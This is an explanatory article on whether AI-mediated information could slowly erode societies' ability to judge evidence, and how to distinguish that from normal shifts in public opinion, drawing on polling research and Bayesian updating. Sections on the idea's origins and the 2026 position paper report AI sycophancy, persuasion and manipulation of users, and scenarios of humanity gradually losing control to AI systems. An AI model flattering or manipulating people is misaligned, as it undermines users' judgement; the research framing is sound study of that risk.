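# Gradual epistemic degradation from AI-mediated information, and how to tell it apart from ordinary changes in public opinion

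## What is the claim that societies are losing the ability to judge information?

Gradual epistemic degradation is a slow and lasting fall in how well a society judges the information it gets. Opinion polls are a poor guide to it. Suppose two countries each have a tax on sugary drinks that 60% of people support. In the first, the health ministry finds that people consume as much sugar as before the tax, and support drops to 40% as people learn this. In the second, support stays at 60% for twenty years, but people gradually lose the ability to tell the ministry's evaluation from a made-up one and believe whichever they read first. Polls would show a large change in the first country and none in the second, even though only the second got worse at judging information.

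Some researchers argue that AI could put real societies in the second country's position, and that their members might not notice. Whether this is happening anywhere is an open empirical question.

"Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and how people acquire it. Epistemic capacity is the ability of a person or a society to tell well-supported claims from badly supported ones and to correct errors. Epistemic degradation is a lasting decline in that capacity, regardless of what people come to believe. The word "lasting" excludes a bad fortnight before an election from which most people recover. More importantly, the definition separates the quality of people's judgement from the truth of their beliefs. People can get worse at judging claims while their beliefs stay true, because they happen to rely on a good source. A well-forged document can also give someone with good judgement a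 false belief.

A society's ability to judge information also depends on more than the average ability of its members. Hardly anyone can check a drug trial themselves, so people rely on regulators, reviewers and reporters who can. If the reporters lose their jobs, the society catches fewer errors, even though individual readers reason as well as before.

An AI-mediated information environment is one in which AI systems write, select or summarise much of what people read and hear, including answers to their questions. This environment is about four years old if the term refers only to chatbots, but long established if it includes social media feeds, where ranking algorithms had been choosing what people see for years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

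### How many people get news and answers from AI

The yearly report on news habits from the Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Oxford, draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news.

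Estimates of how many Americans use AI for information vary with the kind of use a survey asks about. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February. About half used chatbots (49%, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026). About four in ten used them to search for information, but only 13% used them to get news. More people, 60%, read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and another 10% were not sure whether they had. Reported chatbot use has risen since 2024, but Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

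According to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2% of US adults often got news from chatbots in 2025, 7% sometimes did, 16% rarely did and 75% never did. For 2026 the shares were 3%, 12%, 20% and 65%, according to РИА Новости's *Опрос* (2026), a report on Pew's data by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. This report is a second-hand source, but its figures are probably sound, since the 19% it gives for Americans who get their news mainly from social media matches Pew Research Center's *Where Americans are getting their news in the digital age*. A smaller share of US adults, 8%, had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 elections, according to Van Green (2026), *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*.

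A growing minority of people get news from chatbots, while a majority read AI-written answers to questions of some kind. Anyone who thinks AI has already lowered a whole society's judgement would therefore need evidence of harm from something other than chatbot news, such as search summaries, social media feeds, or AI-written text that reaches people through other channels. Chatbot news better supports a forecast about the next twenty years, because its use grew by roughly two-thirds in a year in the US and by two-fifths across the Reuters Institute's markets.

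How people use chatbots bears on the question more directly than how many people use them. The Reuters Institute found that among those who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 34% ask for summaries, and 33% ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. This last group is handing over the judgment itself, though it isn't obvious that they are worse off. The practice ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Readers there may well get a better assessment from a chatbot than from the local press. Much depends on whether users have good reasons to trust the tools. Among chatbot users, 44% trust the news chatbots give them, compared with 17% of everyone else, but a survey of trust can't show which group is right.

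Chatbot users also differ from non-users in age and news habits. They make up 17% of the youngest respondents and 5% of the oldest, and 18% of the most intensive news consumers compared with 7% of people who look at the news once a day. Any simple comparison of users with non-users will mix the effects of these differences with any effects of the chatbots.

### Four claims in one

The claim that AI is wearing away a society's judgement contains four statements:

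- Epistemic capacity falls.
- It falls slowly, over years or decades.
- The people it happens to do not notice.
- AI is a cause of the fall.

The other three statements all assume that societies' ability to judge information falls. If it does, any combination of the three could be true, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A case that doesn't involve AI illustrates this claim well. In *When Society Stops Knowing How to Know* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Alexandra Frye describes finding that the BBC had started to charge overseas readers for its news app. She grants that the charge is commercially reasonable, since good reporting is expensive, but it also removes an easy way to check one outlet's account against another's. She fears that people will lose the habits they use to establish what is true, which she thinks is worse than knowing less.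 If she is right, paywalls could weaken a society's ability to judge information slowly and unnoticed, even in a world without chatbots.

The claim that people do not notice the decline is less certain than it sounds. Frye cites Reuters Institute survey findings in which most respondents worried about their own ability to tell fact from falsehood. People might worry just as much while their judgement improved, so this does not show that they have detected a decline, but it does not look like obliviousness either. Pew's February survey, by Gottfried and colleagues, points the other way. About three in ten US adults said that chatbots help keep them informed, and 5% said that chatbots hurt. The survey cannot show whether AI is improving the three in ten's ability to judge information or whether they have failed to notice a decline, because they would give the same answer in either case.

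Each statement therefore needs its own kind of evidence, and later sections examine them one by one. A short laboratory experiment can test whether people who have used an AI system judge information worse without it, but showing that a society's capacity has fallen requires repeated measurement over many years.

### Slow decline, a single campaign and a sudden collapse

A disinformation campaign is run by someone with a target in mind, and is often timed to an event such as polling day. Investigators can trace it, journalists can debunk it, and researchers can measure how far it shifted a particular belief. It can also succeed against people whose judgement is sound. A slow decline in people's ability to judge information can happen without anyone intending it, and would show up across many topics at once, including ones nobody had lied about.

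*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly distinguishes censorship and propaganda, which work through identifiable mechanisms, from "epistemic erosion", in which no single use of AI undermines shared knowledge and the harm comes from all the uses combined. This may be true, but a critic can't refute it by examining one chatbot and finding it harmless, so the people who make the claim should explain what evidence would count against it.

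A sudden collapse would be hard to miss, for example if forged videos became so common that within a month people stopped believing any recording. Some proposed forms of decline would also be noticeable to the people experiencing them, even if they happened slowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes "epistemic learned helplessness", in which people give up on finding out what is true as the task gets harder. People who have given up generally know it, so this form of decline fits the claim that capacity falls much better than it fits the claim that nobody notices.

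A decline that starts slowly can still end abruptly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios in the debate on existential risk from AI, describes two that do. In the first, which Krook predicted in 2025, human autonomy goes into a "slow and irrevocable decline" until a tipping point, when humanity loses control of society to AI systems. The second is Atoosa Kasirzadeh's, which matters more to the history of the idea.

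### Where the idea comes from

In 2020 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues wrote about "epistemic security", treating the ways a democracy produces and assesses information as worth protecting in their own right. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika included "eroded epistemics" in a list of AI hazards.

The philosopher Kasirzadeh proposed a slow version, accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms build up until society can no longer absorb them. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes her scenario as a combination of manipulation by AI assistants, threats to security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. These converge slowly and then set off an irreversible collapse. The threats to security include "epistemic insecurity" alongside digital and biological threats, so the loss of judgement is one part of a wider disaster in her account.

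In 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*. As Frye summarises it in the Blog of the APA, the paper argues that humanity might lose power without a dramatic AI takeover, through a long series of commercial and political decisions that were each reasonable at the time. The paper is about human influence over society in general, and judgement is only part of that. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) directly links the gradual loss of power to weakening judgement. It warns of "collective cognitive atrophy", in which people come to need AI agents to process information for them and gradually lose power as that reliance grows.

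*AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information. It argues that the way developers build these systems gives AI a hidden influence on what people believe, which social dynamics can then amplify. He, Qiu and colleagues are more hopeful than Krook because they think early intervention could reverse the consequences.

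Another version of the claim doesn't require AI to mislead anyone. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes the word "Epistemia" from earlier work and defines it as a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". A person in that condition asks what sounds right instead of what the evidence supports. This is close to epistemic degradation as defined above, because the answers could all be correct and the person would still have stopped evaluating them. The argument relies on the premise that generative systems have no internal means of forming or revising beliefs. That premise is debatable, but the argument doesn't really need it, because someone who accepts an answer because it reads well has skipped the evaluation regardless of how the system works.

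### The 2026 position paper

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with thirty authors, gives the fullest statement of the worry. It defines epistemic risks as risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep its information environment healthy. This is somewhat broader than epistemic capacity in the sense used here, because it includes the health of the information environment. If AI-generated text filled the web, that environment would get worse even if people and institutions could still judge information as well as before.

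They name three main mechanisms by which AI could bring about "systemic epistemic decline". The first is persuasion and manipulation, which includes deliberate misuse as well as unintended harms such as sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The second is cognitive offloading, or handing a mental task to a tool, which they argue AI allows in a qualitatively different way from earlier technologies. The third is feedback loops, in which people and AI systems keep taking in each other's output and the range of ideas both draw on narrows. They expect the three to amplify one another.

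The paper's claims are hedged, although readers could easily take it for a report that decline is under way. AI "can" persuade and manipulate, offloading is "risking" cognitive decline, and fragmentation "may potentially" follow. Homogenisation, a narrowing of the range of ideas, sources or phrasings in circulation, is the only society-level effect described as already happening in the paper's summary of the mechanisms. It could well lower a society's capacity to catch its own errors, since people who all read the same thing tend to make the same mistakes. But the narrowing is not itself a fall in capacity, and somebody would have to show that it leads to one.

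The overlap in authors is another reason for some caution. The list of authors includes Seger, Kasirzadeh and Zhonghao He, who is the first author of the 2025 paper on the flow of ideas, which Kasirzadeh also co-wrote. The idea has persuaded a good number of serious people, but much of the apparent agreement between these papers comes from the same people writing several of them, and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

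Yang and colleagues take their evidence as a sign that AI could be "an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", though they add that this will not happen by default. A system that can talk people into a false belief can presumably also talk them out of one, and the reader in Budapest who asks a chatbot about a newspaper's record may be getting good advice. Evidence that AI changes people's beliefs, even a great deal, therefore does not settle whether it lowers their ability to judge information.

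## How does public opinion change when people's judgement is intact?

Pollsters have recorded changes in people's political opinions since the 1930s, long before chatbots existed. That record is the baseline for any claim that judgement has declined. Most people knew little about politics throughout the period, so "intact" here means only that judgement is no worse than before.

On most questions, opinion hardly moves. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1988) examined 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had repeated in identical words to Americans between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of them, opinion changed by less than 6 percentage points, the smallest change the researchers could confidently distinguish from sampling error. They also found 556 significant changes, of which 44% were smaller than 10 points.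 Only 13% were as large as 20 or 30 points, and those usually took many years.

### Events and information

In April 1998, 32% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans believed that President Clinton had had an affair with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern. By the end of July, both figures had risen by 14 points, to 46% and 84%, according to *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021), a draft of a book on political persuasion. Clinton admitted to the relationship in August. Each party's supporters had started roughly where their loyalties would suggest, but both groups moved towards the truth as more came out.

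Page and Shapiro could trace nearly all of the 556 opinion changes they studied to events, news or gradual changes in society. During recessions, fewer Americans wanted to spend money on the space programme. More accepted legal abortion after reports that rubella and the drug thalidomide caused birth defects. In a separate analysis of 80 questions that pollsters repeated within weeks or months, the content of television news between the two polls accounted for most of the change. Statements by commentators and supposedly nonpartisan experts were associated with especially large changes. If arms control experts said that a proposed treaty would help the Soviet Union gain missile superiority, the public tended to turn against the treaty.

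Page and Shapiro call these responses sensible, meaning that a rational citizen with typical American values would respond the same way "when exposed to information from the U.S. media". A public that reacts reasonably to a false report meets this standard. The standard therefore doesn't measure whether reporters and experts were accurate, which also matters to a society's epistemic capacity.

### Reaction against current policy

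Many polls ask whether the government should do more or less of something, and the answer depends on what the government is already doing. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, put this into an equation:

ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP

P is the current level of a policy, such as defence spending, and P* is the level the public would like. R is the gap between them, which a "more or less" question measures, and Δ is the change from one year to the next. If spending rises and the preferred level stays the same, fewer people ask for more, much as people stop turning up the heating once the room is warm.

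Wlezien tested the equation on American opinion from 1977 to 1991. He measured R as the percentage of people who said the country spent too little on defence minus the percentage who said it spent too much. No survey measured P*, so he used dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in. With that dislike held constant, each 1% real increase in defence appropriations lowered R by 2.70 points. The exact figure is uncertain because he had only fifteen yearly observations, although it was still 2.46 after he dropped the two years with the largest increases.

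For social programmes the response was much weaker, at 0.18 points for each 1% increase in their combined budget. People did not measurably respond to the budgets of individual programmes, except welfare. Wlezien's explanation is that information about those budgets was harder to find. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka later found that television and newspaper coverage is a good signal of the direction of national policy, and that the public as a whole responds to that signal. People can therefore react to a budget without reading it, as long as somebody reports it.

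The equation also explains how a poll result can stay flat while people's underlying preferences change. Wlezien and Soroka (2019), in *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending*, note that US welfare spending has grown while demand for more has stayed fairly level. If the equation holds, the amount of spending Americans want must have risen roughly as fast as actual spending.

Opinion on immigration is a recent example. The share of Americans who want less immigration was 41% in 2023, 55% in 2024, 30% in 2025 and 29% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Illegal border crossings had fallen sharply by the time of the 2025 poll, and Gallup's *Surge in U.S. Concern About Immigration Has Abated* (2025) credits the Trump administration's visible response with defusing public concern. This fits the thermostatic model. But Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* also mentions changing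 political messages as a likely cause of the swings among Republicans, and the polls alone can't show how much each contributed.

### Cues from parties and leaders

A cue is information about who supports a policy, and it may come without any reason to support it. In the summer of 1971 President Nixon surprised the country by announcing wage and price controls, a major departure from his administration's policy. *The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller, 1992) reports that support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Democratic activists, who already tended to favour controls, hardly changed their views. Support among the public as a whole rose by about 10 points.

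Zaller's wider theory helps explain why the activists moved so much further than everyone else. In the Social Science Research Council's summary, people differ greatly in how much attention they pay to politics, and so in how much they hear from political leaders. They rarely have fixed opinions on specific issues, and they answer pollsters by drawing on whatever considerations are uppermost in their minds. Republican activists would have heard quickly that a Republican president now favoured controls. Anyone who took a sudden change of opinion as a sign of poor judgement would therefore have worried most about some of the most politically engaged people in the country.

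In examples like this, supporters who disagree with a party's new position may leave, making those who remain look as if they changed their minds to follow the party. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, avoided this problem by interviewing the same Danes five times in 2010 and 2011. During that period, the governing Liberal Party came out in favour of cutting the time people could claim unemployment benefit from four years to two, and later of abolishing a popular early retirement scheme. The Danish People's Party also changed its position on unemployment benefit.

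Support for the benefit cut among the two parties' voters rose from 0.57 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow*. Support for abolishing the retirement scheme rose from 0.69 to 0.87 among voters whose party had changed position. Slothuus and Bisgaard estimate that a party's change of position raised its voters' support by around 15 points on both issues, compared with similar people whose party had not changed position.

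Voters don't always follow their party. *Do voters follow?* used repeated interviews with the same people to study a 2014 Norwegian proposal to ban street begging. Party cues had a modest effect, and when a party changed its position on a highly salient issue, its voters did not automatically change theirs.

Whether following a party counts as good judgement depends on why people do it. Slothuus thinks parties mostly inform their voters, but he also points to the many Republicans whom Donald Trump convinced, without evidence, that the result of the 2020 election was misleading. Someone who has agreed with a party for twenty years has some reason to trust it on a subject they haven't studied, whereas someone who would agree with it whatever it said has stopped judging. The two would give the same answers in most polls. People were already following cues in 1971, so finding that they do so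 today is not evidence that their judgement has got worse.

### New generations and new values

National opinion can also change without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people reach voting age. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who is in the population. Its size is the share of the population replaced, multiplied by the difference in support between the newcomers and the people they replace. Suppose that over twenty years a quarter of a country's adults die and young adults take their place. If 30% of those who died supported a policy and 70% of the newcomers do, national support rises by 10 points.

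American support for same-sex marriage grew both through generational replacement and because people changed their minds. Coppock fitted straight lines to Pew Research Center polls from 2001 to 2019 and found that support rose by about 1.7 points a year on average. Younger generations were more favourable, so replacement must have contributed. But support rose in all 25 groups that Pew tracked, including the Silent Generation, born between 1928 and 1945. Nobody new can be born into that generation, so most of the rise within it must have come from people who changed their minds. It is hard to work out exactly how much each process contributed, for the same reasons that long-run test scores are hard to interpret.

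Some of those people probably learned something, for instance that a nephew was gay. Others may have come to care more about equality or less about tradition. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner treat such "cultural shift" issues as a separate type, on which changing values produce long-term trends in opinion. They think the thermostat model describes partisan issues, which make up most of what pollsters ask about. Two people can agree on every fact about same-sex couples and still disagree about marriage, so we can't infer from a change in values alone how well people judge evidence.

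### Groups that disagree often move together

Page and Shapiro later argued in their 1992 book *The Rational Public* that the opinions of different groups usually move in parallel. On most issues, when Democrats become more supportive of a policy, so do Republicans, and the same is true of other groups with different views. The groups can still disagree as much as before. For example, Democrats and Republicans were as far apart on the Lewinsky affair in July 1998 as they had been in April.

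Polls cannot show why groups move together, because different people hear different things. Coppock therefore drew on 23 experiments. Each randomly assigned people to see persuasive information, such as an opinion piece, a video advertisement or a short account of a scientific finding, or to see nothing. He then compared the two groups' policy views. The typical effect was about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, in the direction of the information. Ten days later, between a third and a half of the effect remained. He found no case of backlash, in which evidence against people's views makes them hold those views more strongly.

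Coppock and two colleagues tested the effect of a 1,000-word article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax. The participants, 860 people recruited online and 518 policy professionals, then rated a flat tax from 1 to 7. The table gives the average effect of reading the article, in points on that scale.

| Group | Immediately | After ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans recruited online | 1.13 | 0.91 |
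| Democrats recruited online | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Republican policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Democratic policy professionals | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Every group moved in the same direction, although the effects on the professionals after ten days were too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence that the groups moved "by similar amounts" is weaker. Online, Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, and Coppock's margins of error imply that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. He accepts that effects sometimes differ between groups, but thinks the differences rarely matter politically.

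Whether groups appear to move in parallel also depends on how one measures change. Between 2024 and 2025, the share wanting less immigration fell by 40 points among Republicans (from 88%), 21 among independents (from 51%) and 12 among Democrats (from 28%). As proportions of those starting shares, the falls were similar, at 45%, 41% and 43%.

Coppock's claim covers facts and arguments but not party cues, which can push the two sides in opposite directions. Parallel movement also doesn't prove good judgement. Coppock says that Paul's article lacked strong evidence, yet readers moved towards its position. He warns that false information persuades people just as true information does. The experiments show that people on both sides respond to information, but not that they respond more to good evidence than to bad.

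### Most people have always relied on shortcuts

Complaints about how little voters know go back at least to 1922, when the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that people respond to simplified pictures in their heads that differ sharply from reality. Large surveys in the 1950s and 1960s seemed to support his view. Most Americans knew and cared little about politics, and they appeared to vote largely out of party habit or according to their social background.

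Page and Shapiro accept that people know little, but think their opinions can still have value. In the 1980s an American could have a reasonable view on whether to arm the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's socialist government, without being sure how Nicaragua differed from El Salvador. People can combine their own values with cues from leaders and like-minded citizens they trust, and often reach the opinion they would have reached with more study. This works only if the people they rely on can get accurate information.

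### Do individual errors cancel out?

Page and Shapiro's stronger claim is that the public as a whole can be wiser than its members. We can write each person's opinion as x = t + b + e, where t is what that person would think with full information, b is an error everyone shares, and e is the person's own random error. E nearly disappears in the average of a large population, because people who err in one direction offset those who err in the other. This explains how a poll can be stable from year to year even when many individual answers are close to guesses.

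They also appeal to the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each person independently has a 55% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, a majority of 101 people will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time.

The objection is that averaging does not reduce b. If a misleading report has reached everyone and cut each person's chance of being right to 45%, the theorem works in reverse, and a majority of 1,001 people is wrong more than 99.9% of the time. People also aren't independent if they all get their information from the same place, and homogenisation would make such shared sources more common.

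Page and Shapiro recognize that news can mislead a whole public at once. They tentatively suggest that American news was slanted towards nationalism, capitalism and whoever was in office, and they list cases in which officials deceived the public about foreign affairs. They call the public rational mainly because its opinions are stable, coherent and sensitive to differences between policies, but a public that had accepted the same false story could have all of those qualities. Their argument is a good answer to the claim that polls record only noise, but it can't show that the public is right. That would require knowing how large the shared error is. Researchers have tried to estimate this by asking what people would think if they were better informed.

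### Rapid change, polarisation, error and ignorance

Each of these changes in opinion could have happened while people's judgement stayed intact. The share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell by 25 points, faster than almost any change Page and Shapiro recorded, but people had seen both the government and conditions at the border change in that time.

Parties can polarise even if nobody changes their mind. In the 1970s and 1980s, Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers, on average, about when abortion should be legal, but those averages have since moved far apart. Coppock points out that party cues may have pushed them in opposite directions, but that people may also have sorted themselves into the party that shared their view. If every Democrat who opposed abortion had swapped parties with a Republican who supported it, the parties would have polarised without anyone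 changing their opinion on abortion.

A widespread false belief may reflect one successful deception. In 1964 the US government misled Americans about an attack on its ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, and many believed the government's account. This does not mean they had become worse at judging claims.

Public ignorance is a sign of decline only if it has grown. If a survey next year found that most voters couldn't explain a major policy, researchers would need to compare it with an earlier survey, in which voters might well have done no better.

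## What distinguishes a loss of judgement from a change of opinion?

A change of opinion is a change in what people believe or prefer, while a loss of judgement is a worsening of their updating rule, the way they revise their beliefs in response to new evidence. Either can happen without the other. A juror who changes her mind about the defendant after hearing a new witness keeps the same updating rule. If she drinks three glasses of wine at lunch, her updating rule may get worse even though her belief about the defendant stays the same.

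### A simple model of updating

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a standard for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Under the rule, people multiply their old odds that a claim is true by the evidence's likelihood ratio to get their new odds. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For example, if a test comes out positive for 80% of contaminated wells and 20% of clean ones, a positive result has a ratio of 4. Someone who thought a well was 50% likely to be contaminated, which is odds of 1 to 1, should move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, after a positive result.

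Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and we can then add a term for how much weight people give to evidence:

new log-odds = old log-odds + w × log(likelihood ratio)

Someone with a w of 1 follows Bayes' rule exactly. Someone with a w of 0 ignores the evidence, and someone with a w above 1 overreacts to it. The table gives the new belief of a person who starts at 50%.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | New belief if w = 1 | New belief if w = 0.5 |
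|---|---|---|
| 1 (worthless) | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 59% |
| 4 | 80% | 67% |
| 16 | 94% | 80% |

Suppose the residents of two towns each think it 50% likely that their well is contaminated. In the first town, they see a test result that is twice as likely if the well is contaminated as if it is clean. They give it full weight and end up at 67%. In the second, they see a result that is four times as likely if the well is contaminated, but they treat it as only twice as likely and also end up at 67%. Pollsters would get identical answers in the two towns, although people in the second are worse at using evidence. The pollsters would need to know how strong the evidence was to tell the towns apart, so opinion data alone can't show whether judgement has declined.

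The model leaves out an important kind of mistake, which is misjudging how strong the evidence is. Worthless evidence has a ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so in the model it has no effect on anyone, whatever their w. In practice, people fall for fabricated reports because they misjudge the ratio. For instance, someone who treats an invented test result as if it had a ratio of 3 would go from 50% to 75%. Good judgement therefore involves estimating the strength of evidence as well as giving it the right weight.

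### How closely do people follow Bayes' rule?

Political scientists disagree about how far party loyalty distorts the way voters learn. *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) compared yearly changes in presidential approval among Democrats and Republicans between 1953 and 1988, and found a correlation of 0.77. If people had filtered out bad news about their own party's president, their approval would have held steady while everyone else's fell. Each party's supporters also moved about as far as independents did, with no clear sign that they moved less when the news was bad for their side. However, the study had only 29 yearly changes, so it could have missed a moderate bias.

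The political scientist Larry Bartels drew the opposite conclusion from the same approval data. In *Beyond the Running Tally* (2002), he described party loyalty as a pervasive influence on how people see political events. He reasoned that unbiased people who keep receiving the same news should come to agree, but Democrats and Republicans stayed far apart.

Both conclusions depend on assumptions that rarely hold in politics. In *Bayesian Updating of Political Beliefs*, part of a doctoral dissertation, Bullock (2007) works out when people who follow Bayes' rule will end up agreeing. Among other things, they must receive the same news and interpret it the same way, and what they are learning about must not change in the meantime. If the question is whether a president is doing well, they must also want the same things from him. In a later article, Bullock concluded that disagreement between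 parties is never clear evidence of bias. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show that two ideally rational people can move further apart while seeing the same endless stream of evidence. Growing polarisation is therefore weak evidence of a loss of judgement.

It is sometimes reasonable to discount evidence that conflicts with what one already thinks. Gerber and Green imagine a manager who has reviewed an employee's work, asked a dozen of his colleagues about it, and concluded that he is doing badly. Another colleague then says that he is very capable. The manager would be right to suspect that this colleague is mistaken. But under Bayes' rule, her opinion of the employee should rise slightly, so it would be more worrying if it didn't change at all.

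In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) avoided the problem of unknown evidence by setting its strength himself. He recruited 990 Americans online in September 2015 and asked how likely they thought various political statements were to be true, such as that median household income, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by more than 4% from 2009 to 2012. For each statement, a computer then gave participants four signals, one at a time, each either "true" or "false". Hill told them that the signals were right three times out of four on average, which gives each one a likelihood ratio of 3. Participants had the best chance of a bonus if they reported their real beliefs.

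Hill estimated that w was 0.73, so someone who started at 50% would move to 69% after one "true" signal, instead of the 75% that Bayes' rule implies. Participants gave a weight of 1.06 to signals that agreed with their initial belief, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, and 0.59 to signals that contradicted it. Despite this bias, they moved in the right direction. The statement about income was true, and the average belief in it rose from 50% to 70% among Democrats and from 63% to 74% among Republicans. People who followed Bayes' rule would have moved much further, since three "true" signals and one "false" one should take someone from the average starting point of 58% to over 92%.

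In the model above, people keep all of their old belief and add the new evidence to it. Hill allowed the weight on the old belief to vary too, and estimated it at 0.61. At that weight, someone who was 90% sure in one round would in effect begin the next at 79%. Careless answers may explain part of this drop, because they would make each round's answer a poorer guide to the next.

These estimates give a baseline from before chatbots, at least for people who take part in paid online studies. A researcher who repeated the experiment today and again found a w of 0.73 would have found no decline. But Hill told his participants how reliable the signals were, and outside the laboratory people usually have to work that out themselves. People could still have a w of 0.73 in his experiment after losing the ability to tell a real government report from a forged one.

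### Do beliefs follow strong evidence and ignore weak evidence?

Evidence responsiveness is how much more people's beliefs move in response to strong evidence than to poor evidence. To measure it, researchers can randomly assign people to see strong, weak or worthless evidence for the same claim, and record their beliefs before and after. The amount of movement matters less than how it varies with the quality of the evidence. If one group moves 20 points after reading about a large medical trial and 2 points after reading an anonymous rumour, it is responding to the strength of the evidence. A group that moves 11 points after each has the same average movement but no evidence responsiveness. Researchers can't distinguish these groups using the persuasion experiments that Coppock compiled.

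Comparing how people update their beliefs with what Bayes' rule implies probably measures a real skill. *Bayesian or biased?* made this comparison for political beliefs and found that people more inclined to think analytically updated more closely in line with the rule. It found little evidence that such people merely use their reasoning to defend their party.

Researchers need to record beliefs directly, because people don't reliably report how their own opinions have changed. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read conflicting studies of whether it deters murder, and both groups said the studies had strengthened their original views. Gerber and Green point out that the experiment relied on participants' own descriptions of how their opinions had changed. Another team measured opinions before and after in 1993 and found no such polarisation, though a further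 study in 1995 did.

Survey answers may also differ from beliefs. In *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters' Perception of the Facts?*, an article from Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research, Bullock says that the gap between the parties on factual questions collapses when interviewers even slightly encourage people to say "I don't know". Some people who seem unmoved by evidence may be giving the answer that flatters their party.

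Even a well-run test of evidence responsiveness has limits. Someone has to decide how strong each piece of evidence is, and experts may disagree. The researchers also choose what participants read, so the test doesn't capture how people or algorithms make that choice at home. They must also decide whether participants may use a chatbot. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that people who rely on accurate AI answers can lose the understanding that would justify their beliefs. Such people might do very well on the test with a chatbot and badly without one, and the results wouldn't settle whether that counts as a loss of judgement.

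### What would people think if they knew more?

The informed-opinion counterfactual is an estimate of what a population would think if it were better informed. Researchers can compare this estimate with what people currently think and treat the gap as a sign of how far ignorance distorts opinion.

Bartels used this method in a 1996 study of the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He explains in *The Irrational Electorate*, in The Wilson Quarterly, that nobody had an objective standard for telling reliable political cues from unreliable ones, so he asked whether poorly informed voters made the same choices as well-informed voters with similar characteristics. Suppose a candidate gets 50% of the vote among poorly informed nurses in their forties and 30% among well-informed nurses of the same age. The method would predict that a poorly informed nurse in this group who became well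 informed would have a 30% chance of voting for that candidate. Repeating this for every kind of voter estimates how the whole electorate would vote if everyone were well informed.

Bartels found that an individual's probability of voting for a candidate differed by about 10 percentage points, on average, from what it would have been with full information. Many of these errors cancelled out across the electorate, as Page and Shapiro would expect, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have among fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better.

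Althaus argues in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) that respondents' errors in opinion polls fail to cancel out partly because political knowledge is unevenly spread across society. If one group knows much more about politics than another, a poll can reflect the first group's interests better than the second's, even though it counts everyone equally.

A serious weakness of this method is that well-informed people also differ from others in personality, interests and upbringing, and no survey records all of these differences. A nurse who follows politics closely may vote differently from her colleagues because of her personality or upbringing, in which case teaching them the same facts wouldn't make them vote like her.

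The political scientist James Fishkin avoids this problem by giving people the information and measuring how their opinions change. In his deliberative polls, organisers survey a random sample of the public, invite them to spend a weekend reading balanced briefings, questioning experts and talking in small groups, and then survey them again. When electricity companies in Texas held a series of these polls in the 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The result still depends on who wrote the briefings and chose the experts.

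A large gap between current and informed opinion doesn't imply poor judgement. The Texans changed their minds so much because they had lacked information and could use it when they got it. People who had lost the ability to judge evidence might leave such a weekend with the opinions they arrived with, and the organisers would find no gap. Or they might believe whatever the briefing said, which would look just like learning unless the organisers also tested a bad briefing.

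### How quickly do errors get corrected?

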